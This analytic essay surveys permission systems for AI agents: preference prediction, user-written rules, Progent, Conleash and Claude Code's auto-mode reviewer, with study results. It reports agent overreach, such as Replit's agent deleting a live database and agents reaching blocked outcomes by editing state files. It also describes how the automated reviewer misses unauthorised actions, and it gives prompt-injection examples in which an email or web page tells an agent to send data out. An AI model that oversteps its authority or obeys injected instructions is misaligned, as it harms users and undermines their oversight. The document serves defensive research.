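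People's stated privacy preferences often differ from their behaviour, which researchers call the privacy paradox. One person in Flemings and Annavaram's data agreed that it usually bothers them when online companies ask for personal information, but reported often sharing details such as their name or ID number with chatbots. Overall, stated attitudes were often not the best predictor of people's answers.

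This may be rational. The traveller can dislike handing over documents and still prefer that to missing the flight. A person's general attitude doesn't show what they would accept to get a particular benefit, so an agent that applied it strictly could be as wrong as one that ignored it.

A more serious weakness of revealed preferences is that people share more data than they need to. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97 per cent of participants allowed access to unnecessary data at least once. Participants shared unnecessary data 78 per cent of the time when they mistakenly believed the task needed it, and 38 per cent of the time even when they recognised that it did not.

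Groschupp and colleagues included six tasks in which an app asked for something it clearly had no reason to have at that moment. Participants refused only 55 per cent of these requests, so a model that copied every user perfectly would have approved the other 45 per cent. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six without any information about the user, which would give them an agreement score of only 55 per cent. Personalisation made Mistral worse on these tasks, doubling the share of requests it approved when the user had refused, from 4.4 to 8.8 per cent.

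The problem gets worse if the history comes from confirmation prompts that nobody read. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its prompts, so a predictor that approved everything would agree with them about 97 per cent of the time while offering no protection.

Groschupp and colleagues tried to elicit more considered preferences by showing participants some of the model's decisions and reasons. In 611 cases where the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to allow a request, participants sided with the model 49 per cent of the time, sided against it 42 per cent of the time, and were unsure in the rest. They accepted the model's decision in about 60 per cent of cases where it had refused something they had allowed, but in only 27 per cent of cases where it had allowed something they had refused.

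The reasons may have supplied facts that people had missed. Participants who changed their minds often said that the model had taken account of how the app worked. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a correct explanation from a merely persuasive one. The 27 per cent could therefore be good or bad, since it includes people who had protected their data and then accepted an argument for giving it up. An experiment could help by showing some participants an equally fluent argument for the opposite decision. If they accepted it just as often, the 49 per cent would be weak evidence of what people want on reflection.

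The difference between 60 and 27 per cent supports letting an agent refuse or ask on fairly weak evidence of a preference, but requiring much stronger evidence before it shares something. Refusing can also harm the user, as it did the applicant who lost the flat, so the agent should tell the user what it withheld and let them reverse the decision while that still helps.

### New situations and changed minds

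Even an accurate record of someone's preferences can become outdated. Wu and colleagues give the example of a recipient the user once trusted but no longer does. Flemings and colleagues add that people may grow more cautious with age, and that ARIEL cannot detect such changes. Neither study could measure how preferences change, because each participant answered a single questionnaire. Flemings and colleagues know of no public data that follows people's privacy choices over time.

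An agent's own conduct can also change a user's preferences. In Wu and colleagues' study, 17.2 per cent of participants never chose "always share" when the imaginary assistant asked for necessary data only, compared with 25.6 per cent when it also asked for unnecessary data. Permissions that someone gave while the agent seemed competent may therefore not reflect what they would allow after it had made a mistake.

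Automation makes a change of mind harder to notice, because the user no longer makes the decisions that would reveal it. Flemings and colleagues suggest occasionally asking the user to confirm a decision that the agent could have made alone. If the agent did this at random for one in 20 automatic decisions, it would make an average of 19 decisions on the old preference after a change of mind before it asked. That may be tolerable for restaurant bookings but not for medical records. The agent should also never store its own predictions as the user's decisions, because it would become more confident without learning anything.

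Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that learns guidelines from a developer's decisions and feedback. It adjusts when a coding agent asks for input as the developer's preferences change between tasks and over time. Users also need to be able to correct what a system has learned. Michael and Roesner found that few systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted.

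A preference can stay the same and still not apply to a new situation. Yan describes Janus, which includes an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Such an assistant could turn the traveller's approval for New York into "airlines may have my passport number for international flights" or "travel companies may have my passport number". Both rules fit the one recorded decision, but only the second would allow sharing the number with the reservation site.

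ARIEL asks the user about new situations, so it needs a long and varied history to be useful. When Flemings and colleagues reduced the number of past decisions from 60 to 20, its accuracy fell only slightly, but it decided far fewer requests itself. Past decisions can also contradict each other. One participant refused to share bank details with a financial service for making transactions, then agreed to the same disclosure when no purpose was stated. Such contradictions explained 5 of the 20 ARIEL errors that the researchers examined, and correct reasoning from the record would not have prevented those errors.

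If an agent relies on stored preferences, an attacker who can alter its memory can give it permissions that the user never granted.

### The privacy cost of the profile

A personalised agent has to record what someone considers secret in order to protect it. Ana, who is hiding her job search from her manager, might refuse to let the agent mention interviews at work. Anyone who read the stored refusal would learn that she had interviews to hide. ARIEL's rankings can similarly reveal which relatives and friends someone trusts least.

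The methods expose this information in different ways. Wu and colleagues' predictor sends a user's decisions and personal details to a company's language model, and its collaborative filter needs the decisions of many users in one place. Groschupp and colleagues' method needs only a statement, which the user can read in full and change. ARIEL does not need data from other users and can run on a model small enough to keep the profile on a personal device, but it performs less well that way. With Gemma 3 4B, a model of that size, its F1 score for appropriate requests was 75.5 per cent on the voice-assistant data and 80.4 per cent on the student records, 12 and 4 points lower than with GPT-5.

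An agent can also store less. It can remember that the traveller shared a passport number without keeping the number itself, and it can delete old decisions that no longer influence new ones. But a record of decisions without their context is a poor guide to later requests. A note that the traveller "shared a passport number" is much more likely to lead to the wrong decision than one that also includes the airline and the international flight.

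### Decisions that affect other people

A traveller's preference can settle whether the reservation site gets their own passport number, but it carries less weight when the number belongs to a travelling companion. In Groschupp and colleagues' study, participants decided whether apps could access their contacts, and one expressed no real concern about their personal data. Such a person can reasonably be relaxed about their own details, but the people in their address book have not agreed to have theirs shared.

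None of the experiments properly tests whether an agent's decisions are fair to people other than the user. Flemings and colleagues treat every disclosure as being about the user. Wu and colleagues included data such as a child's name, but they judged predictions by whether they matched the user's choice, not whether that choice was fair to the child, so a predictor could be right every time on their test and still harm other people.

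The same problem arises with actions. In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to cancel a computing job that might have belonged to a colleague. If the user had cancelled other people's jobs before, a predictor might learn that the user doesn't mind doing so, even though the colleague would. An agent that screens job applicants could likewise learn a manager's prejudices from past rejections and apply them to new candidates, doing more harm the more accurately it had learned them.

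A complete ban on decisions that affect others would make an agent useless, since almost every email mentions someone else. People routinely give a restaurant a friend's name or tell a colleague that someone is ill, and ordinary norms permit much of this. A workable limit would let the user's preferences make the agent more careful than those norms require, but not less careful with other people's information, money or property. The user could ask it never to mention a friend's illness, but being casual about their own medical records would not entitle them to have it publish the friend's.

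For anything beyond the ordinary norms, the agent needs permission from the person affected or from someone with authority over the resource, such as the cluster's administrator.

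## Do rules written in advance replace decisions at runtime?

An agent that predicts what a user wants can be wrong without the user seeing what it assumed. With a standing rule, the user decides in advance. For example, a traveller could decide once that only airlines may have their passport number, and never have to answer a prompt about it. Rules can replace prompts only if people are willing to decide in advance. In August 2026, Yan tested whether they are.

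### How a standing rule reaches a decision

The proxy that Yan built to check an agent's tool calls applies rules in four steps.

1. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and expected inputs. It labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something, and the proxy stores the labels.
2. When the agent calls the tool, the proxy looks up the user's rule for each label. Each rule is "allow", "ask" or "never".
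3. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.
4. If no rule matches, or the model was unsure of the labels, the proxy asks the user.

If the answers are ranked allow < ask < never, K is the set of labels on a call and r(k) is the user's rule for label k, the decision is

max r(k) over all k in K.

Suppose the traveller allows spending but has chosen "ask" for sending information. A flight-booking tool does both, so the agent has to ask before it books. If the traveller had chosen "never" for sending information, the agent could not book any flight, because every airline needs the passenger's name.

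### Rules about tools and rules about consequences

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules name specific tools and inputs. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The rules let the agent read the 20 most recent emails and send Slack messages only to that account. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules. It blocks any call that matches neither, whereas Yan's proxy would ask the user.

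Writing such rules for every task would take longer than many of the tasks. Progent therefore has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. An injected instruction might persuade that model to loosen the rules, so Progent also checks each revision. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. A revision P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

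A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, checks whether a revision only narrows what is allowed. If so, the revision takes effect at once. Otherwise, it needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the researchers had it approve every widening of the rules automatically. Most of the reduction came from the first set of rules, written before the agent had read anything an attacker could touch, which alone cut the rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed that first set and every widening, no attack succeeded.

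Progent works well here because most of the attacks need a call that the task does not. It cannot stop an attack that stays within the permitted calls, such as one that steers a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. It also would not settle what a user means by "old branches" once a rule allows the agent to delete branches. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Models make mistakes too, and Wang and colleagues cite another system, AgentSpec, in which model-written rules missed nearly 30 per cent of the necessary restrictions.

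Rules about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, are easier for most people to understand because they require no knowledge of tool calls. But software then has to work out which tools have which consequences, and Yan found that this step is unreliable. Three people labelled 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the full set of human labels 69 per cent of the time and the main label 90 per cent of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules on all 120 tools, the rules failed to block 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked.

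The labels also describe what a tool can do in general, so an email tool gets the same label whether the agent is sending its user a reminder or sending the user's bank details to a stranger. A Progent rule can distinguish these cases by the recipient's address, but someone has to know which addresses to allow.

### Yan's experiment

Yan labelled the actions in the experiment by hand to test the rules separately from the labelling. The 113 participants were US adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. The tasks required 11 of these. The other seven were overreach, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three designs.

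- Per-action approval: participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Automated review: a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- User-written rules: before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

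| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. That difference means about 1.4 more overreach actions got through per person. Participants allowed nearly all the required actions in every design, so the groups that blocked more overreach were not simply refusing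 everything.

The rules reduced prompts by about 40 per cent compared with per-action approval, but did not reliably save time. They saved an adjusted 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, since people write the rules only once.

The comparison with automated review is limited because the model in this study only chose which actions to ask the participant about and never blocked any. The result therefore provides little evidence about a reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions itself.

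Most of the rules participants wrote left the decision to runtime. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

Across the 35 participants there were 245 overreach actions. "Allow" rules let 15 of them run, "never" rules blocked 31, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. Together, the "allow" and "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 actions they decided, or about two-thirds, which is slightly better than per-action approval. People who choose "never" may be more cautious, so this is not a fair test of rules against prompts. But the design's whole shortfall against per-action approval came from how people answered the prompts. If the rule-writers had approved each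 kind of overreach at the same rate as the per-action group, about 81 of the 199 would have run instead of 133, and the design would have blocked around 61 per cent overall.

### Why did people with rules approve more?

Approval fatigue does not explain the result, because people with rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved every action, and about as many as those with automated review. The way participants joined the study does not explain it either. Yan added 19 of the 35 rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but the gap between rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people assigned at random. That estimate is less precise because only 16 of those people had written rules.

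Selection explains part of the high approval rate. Participants who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the people who answered those prompts were more permissive. This inflates the 66.8 per cent approval rate but not the overall difference in blocking, which covers every participant and every action.

Another possibility is that writing rules falsely reassures people. Someone who has just written them may feel that whatever reaches them has already passed some check, when "ask" means that nobody has checked it yet. The experiment did not test this, but participants reported feeling highly in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, so people with weaker protection evidently did not notice that it was weaker.

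The measure is also open to objection, because Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it when asked. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved it, as did 88 per cent of the per-action group. Someone who accepts travel insurance because they want it has not failed to protect themselves. Approvals that contradicted participants' earlier answers are harder to excuse. Before the task, participants had said what the assistant should do in similar cases. Rule-writers later received prompts about 56 actions of a kind they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. The details may have changed their minds, or they may have clicked without much thought.

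The study's setting limits how far its results apply to real use. The money and messages were imaginary, and people would probably be more careful with real ones. But 39 per cent of the actions were overreach, which is probably far more than a real assistant would attempt. People tend to miss a larger share of bad actions when these are rare, so real users might catch a smaller share. It isn't possible to tell from the study which effect is larger.

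The high share of overreach also makes "never" look better than it would in ordinary life. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything legitimate. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known that both actions would be overreach, and they might reasonably want an assistant to read their messages on another day.

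The categories were also broad, and a broad category can make "ask" the best rule available. In the earlier payment example, the benefit is €20, the possible loss is €500 and a prompt costs €2. Suppose the user never rejects a wanted payment but rejects a third of unwanted ones, the same share of overreach that Yan's rule-writers rejected. "Allow" is then best if fewer than 1.2 per cent of payments are unwanted, "never" if more than 5.1 per cent are, and "ask" in between. If nine in ten payments are fares, of which 0.5 per cent are unwanted, and the rest are optional extras, of which 30 per cent are unwanted, then 3.45 per cent of all payments are unwanted and "ask" is the best single rule. With separate rules, "allow" would be best for fares and "never" for extras.

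| Rules for spending | Average value per payment | Prompts per 100 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | €2.06 | 0 |
| Ask about everything | €5.81 | 100 |
| Allow fares, never buy extras | €15.66 | 0 |

A user who can set only one rule for all spending should choose "ask". Two narrower rules would leave them much better off, with no prompts. Yan likewise suggests more specific rules, based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, but did not test whether people would use them to commit to decisions in advance.

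### How "always allow" widens permissions

Users also create rules unintentionally, by clicking "always allow" on a prompt they are tired of seeing. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong. A user asks an agent to answer a product enquiry. When the agent asks to search a sales folder for prices, the user clicks "always allow" for the search tool. Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home folder, finds sensitive files, compresses them and emails them out with a mail tool that the user has also approved. Every step is within the permissions the user granted, though the user had only price lists in mind.

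Each such click adds a set of actions R to what the agent may already do, S:

S₁ = S₀ ∪ R₁, S₂ = S₁ ∪ R₂, and so on, so that S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ …

Permissions can only grow unless someone removes one. Progent's rules, by contrast, can only narrow permissions unless someone approves expanding them. Wang and colleagues link the lack of a way to reduce permissions to real damage. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work.

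According to Anthropic's figures, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had, as of June 2026, written a rule by hand that allows some shell commands without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so a rule that allows one permits almost as much as a rule that allows every command. If these are all shares of the same users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one that covers almost anything. The proportion of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off.

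These figures count broad rules and don't measure harm. Some of the developers may work in a sandbox where a bad command can do little damage, and others may have judged the risk and accepted it. But the rules stay in force when the same person moves to a riskier project. Claude Code's auto mode now suspends rules this broad because they would let commands skip its reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

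### Reusing one approval in later cases

Conleash, the system that Li and colleagues built, replaces "always allow" with a choice of limits. When the agent wants to search for prices, the user can allow searches in the current file only or anywhere in the sales folder. Conleash describes each call by four properties:

- where the input comes from
- where the output goes
- how sensitive the data is
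- what the call does, such as read or delete

A later call runs without a prompt only if it falls within an approved limit on all four. A search of the sales folder would run, but a search of the home folder would trigger a new prompt with new options.

Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside the project folder to external recipients". Conleash tracks sensitive data as it passes from one tool to the next, so under this rule it would block an email containing those files to an external recipient even if the agent had compressed them first.

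Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 recorded or constructed sequences of tool calls. It let 98.3 per cent of harmless calls run and caught 99.4 per cent of those that went beyond what the user had approved. They wrote the benchmark themselves, so the results from 50 real agent sessions are more informative. In those sessions, Conleash detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a limit (95.5 per cent). About one in five of the 1,435 calls crossed a limit, so users would still have had several decisions to make per session. When Conleash detects a crossing, it usually asks the user, which protects only users who answer well. In Yan's study, participants approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their own "ask" rules sent back to them.

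In a study of 16 people, participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when Conleash offered limits as when they could only grant permission for the whole tool. This suggests that people will commit to a rule if it is narrow enough. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash, and the other had no preference. But people's preference for an interface is weak evidence that it protects them, as participants' strong feelings of control in Yan's experiment showed. One study of 16 people also cannot show how well their rules would hold up after months of use.

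Even a narrow rule can suit one request and not the next. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for comparing ways to involve users in permissions, gives the example of an email asking the user's agent for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and often only the user can tell. Approving a cousin's request doesn't establish whether the agent should share the details with the next person who writes, even though both requests involve the same tool, data and purpose.

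Brigham and colleagues compared six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from users could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce users' effort, but no design was best in every situation. The simulations included realistic behaviour such as fatigue, but they cannot show how a real person would react on discovering that one click had become a general rule.

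Yan suggests that a system could look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a narrower rule for them to confirm. For example, if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could propose an "allow" rule for that recipient only. Confirmation matters because practitioners judge a permission partly by whether the action fits the current task, as Salerno and colleagues found. A developer may let an agent edit configuration files while setting up a project but not while fixing a typo. A rule that records only the tool and the folder would treat both cases the same.

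### Changing a rule afterwards

Michael and Roesner, whose tests of commercial agents appear above, also compared how 21 research proposals let users set permissions, turn those choices into internal rules and enforce them. Twelve are designed to keep the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven express rules in a precise formal language, and 12 enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None does all three. People are more likely to commit to a rule if they can take it back, but only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

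Commercial agents generally did better at this, with exceptions. Michael and Roesner gave Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, access to a folder and found no way to withdraw it within the app. A new session started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

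In the system that *AC4A* (2026) describes, a user can remove a permission and wrongly assume that the agent has lost access, because another permission may cover the same data. Suppose a user lets an agent read their calendar for October and later for the whole year. If they delete the October permission because of a medical appointment that month, the agent can still see the appointment. AC4A leaves users to manage such overlaps themselves. A safer design would let them name the access they want to end and have the software find every permission that grants it.

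## Can a second model approve actions in the user's place?

Standing rules cover only the cases their author thought of, and confirmation prompts don't protect a user who approves them without reading. An automated reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode can assess unforeseen actions and isn't subject to fatigue, but it has to infer what the user authorised without asking them. Auto mode is the best-documented example because Anthropic has published its design, default rules and some test results.

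### How auto mode reviews an action

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Auto mode divides them into three tiers.

- Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow standing rules allow.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can normally see and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
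- The reviewer checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The review has two stages. First, the model allows or blocks the action without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the model reviews the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

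The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because injected instructions arrive in them. If a web page contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer does not receive the page, but it still sees that the agent is trying to send passwords without a request from the user.

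The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found the name in the cluster's records or invented it. When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's explanations and the tool results, it became worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

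When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the user gets confirmation prompts again. In March 2026, a run with nobody available to answer ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now leaves the blocked action undone and carries on.

### What counts as consent

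A guide to auto mode's settings, also from Anthropic, describes how the reviewer weighs its rules against the user's wishes.

1. Hard denials block an action whatever the user says. The built-in one covers data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service.
2. Soft denials block other risky actions, such as deploying to a live system or force-pushing.
3. Exceptions lift a soft denial for a routine pattern that the user or their company has approved.
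4. Explicit consent lifts any remaining soft denial, if the user's message describes the exact action.

A user who wants to send data outside has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can add their own hard denials, but anyone who replaces the built-in list instead of adding to it loses the rule against exfiltration. By default, auto mode also never approves a command that it recognises as deleting the home folder or the whole disk.

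Explicit consent has to be specific. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not, and neither does "you can force-push", because it does not name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it should last. This resembles binding an approval to the action on the screen, except that a model judges whether the approval matches the action.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If they write "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes that the default rules would allow. But the reviewer finds these limits by rereading the conversation before each decision, so a limit can be lost when the conversation is compacted, as apparently happened to Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. Compaction does not affect deny rules in the settings.

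The default rules also settle questions on which teams disagree. In March, auto mode blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues, but it now allows them. A team that wants a person to check these pushes can add an "ask" rule, which always produces a prompt when it matches a command, but the rule can miss a push command written in an unusual way.

### Anthropic's test results

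In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more actions that overreach. Anthropic accepts this because auto mode is meant to work without constant interruptions.

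A needless block costs little, since the agent usually just tries another way. In the earlier payment example, a reviewer that caught 83 per cent of unwanted payments, rejected 0.4 per cent of wanted ones and never interrupted the user would be worth

0.02 × 0.83 × 500 − 0.98 × 0.004 × 20 ≈ €8.22

per payment. That is slightly more than the €8 value of a prompt to a person who catches everything, because the prompt costs €2 of the person's attention. The rates come from coding, though, and may not carry over to payments.

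The 17 per cent is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 misses in 52 cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. Auto mode's catch rate for this kind of case could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 91 per cent.

The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions where an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Auto mode may also have let through some actions that a person had stopped.

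When the reviewer failed to block an action it should have blocked, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, as with the earlier request to "clean up the PR". In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

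Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it was meant mainly for people who would otherwise skip the prompts. In August, the company claimed that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested, including the study in which 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Both statements can be true because few people review carefully all day. Two outside firms, in work arranged with Anthropic, tested auto mode with simulated attacks and found that it stopped most or all of them.

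### From an option to the default

Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, but large companies and customers of cloud providers still had to opt in. Its extension to most Claude apps, announced on 22 October, was due to start the following week.

According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode is the default from version 2.1.283 on every plan and provider for people using Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start with manual prompts. From version 2.1.302, scripted runs with no permission mode set also start with manual prompts.

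The default matters because it puts people in auto mode whom Anthropic did not have in mind in March. Someone who deliberately chose manual prompts keeps them, but a careful reviewer who never changed a setting now starts in auto mode. For that reviewer, auto mode should be compared with their own catch rate, not the average tester's.

### Do the flagged sessions show that auto mode is safer?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.

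Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

Selection alone could produce such a gap, because these are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which do serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic has not published how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

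Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the comparison could overstate auto mode's benefit. Those who chose it may have worked on safer projects or used newer models, since auto mode does not support older ones. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because auto mode lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more opportunities to do harm.

The grading could also favour auto mode. If the reviewer mistakes "clean up the PR" for consent to a force-push, a similar model may grade the force-push as requested, and the harm isn't counted. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because to reduce a true rate of 6.3 per cent to 2.4, the grader would have to miss about 62 per cent of the harmful auto mode sessions and none of the manual ones. Selection is a more serious problem. The comparison gives some reason to think that auto mode is no worse than manual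 approval as people practise it, but not that it halves the rate of serious harm.

### An independent test on ambiguous requests

The typical auto mode miss that Anthropic reports concerns consent, so requests with unclear limits should be particularly hard for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the AmPermBench benchmark. Its 128 prompts make the user's goal clear but leave open which things the agent may touch, how many, or how risky the change may be. Machine Heart's article about the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the four tasks as cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out files left by earlier builds.

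Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority (95 per cent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4). The study's error rates and Machine Heart's counts together imply the following breakdown of the 253 actions.

| | Unauthorised | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| Action skipped review | 51 | 42 |

The 51 unauthorised actions that skipped review were edits to files in the project folder. When the command an agent expected to use was missing, it often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Auto mode's second tier treats such edits as harmless because version control can reverse them, but reversing an edit is little help if another program has already acted on it.

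Of the actions it did check, the reviewer blocked 30 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 32 per cent of the authorised ones, so on these prompts its blocks were almost unrelated to whether the user had consented. It seems to have responded instead to how dangerous an action looked. Machine Heart reports that auto mode blocked 9.2 per cent of authorised actions in low-risk settings and 34.8 per cent in high-risk ones.

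Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so they do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17 per cent. Since their test in April, Anthropic has changed the reviewer's default model from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and added many rules, so the current version may do better.

A deeper difficulty with any such test is that someone has to decide what an ambiguous request authorised. According to Machine Heart, Claude Opus made these judgements and people checked them. But people often can't tell either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 changes that an agent might make during office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. The majority agreed with the benchmark's answer on 72 of the other 78. An outsider can therefore recognise clear cases fairly reliably, but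 on the rest even a better reviewer would be missing the same information as the three people.

### Commands that hide their effects

A reviewer can also know exactly what the user authorised but not what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build files. In another, an instruction stored in the project makes the same command delete the source code and its history.

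One test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Caper is a system that first runs each command in a sandbox, gives a separate model a short report of what changed, and undoes the command if that model blocks it. Replacing auto mode's reviewer with Caper cut the harm to 6.9 per cent and blocked only 2.0 per cent of the harmless versions.

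The reviewer in both arrangements was an OpenAI model, so these figures do not measure the product Anthropic's customers use. The tasks also favour Caper, because each hides its harm in code that a text-based reviewer may never see. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harm only from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent. But the main comparison used the same agent and reviewing model in both arrangements, so it is good evidence that seeing an action's effects helps the reviewer.

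Caper resembles YoloFS in holding back an agent's changes, but it has an independent model judge them first, whereas YoloFS leaves this to the agent and then the user. Like YoloFS, Caper cannot undo effects outside the sandbox, and a malicious program could detect the test and behave well until it was over.

### Willison's case for a sandbox

Simon Willison objected to auto mode on the day of its release in March. He argued that defences against prompt injection that rely on a model are inherently unpredictable, and said he trusted a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules much more. In August, he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubted that any version could stop a package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions led the agent to install a second, malicious one. Later that month, an outside researcher reported a successful attack.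 In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with the researcher that only a sandbox is safe when attackers might target an agent.
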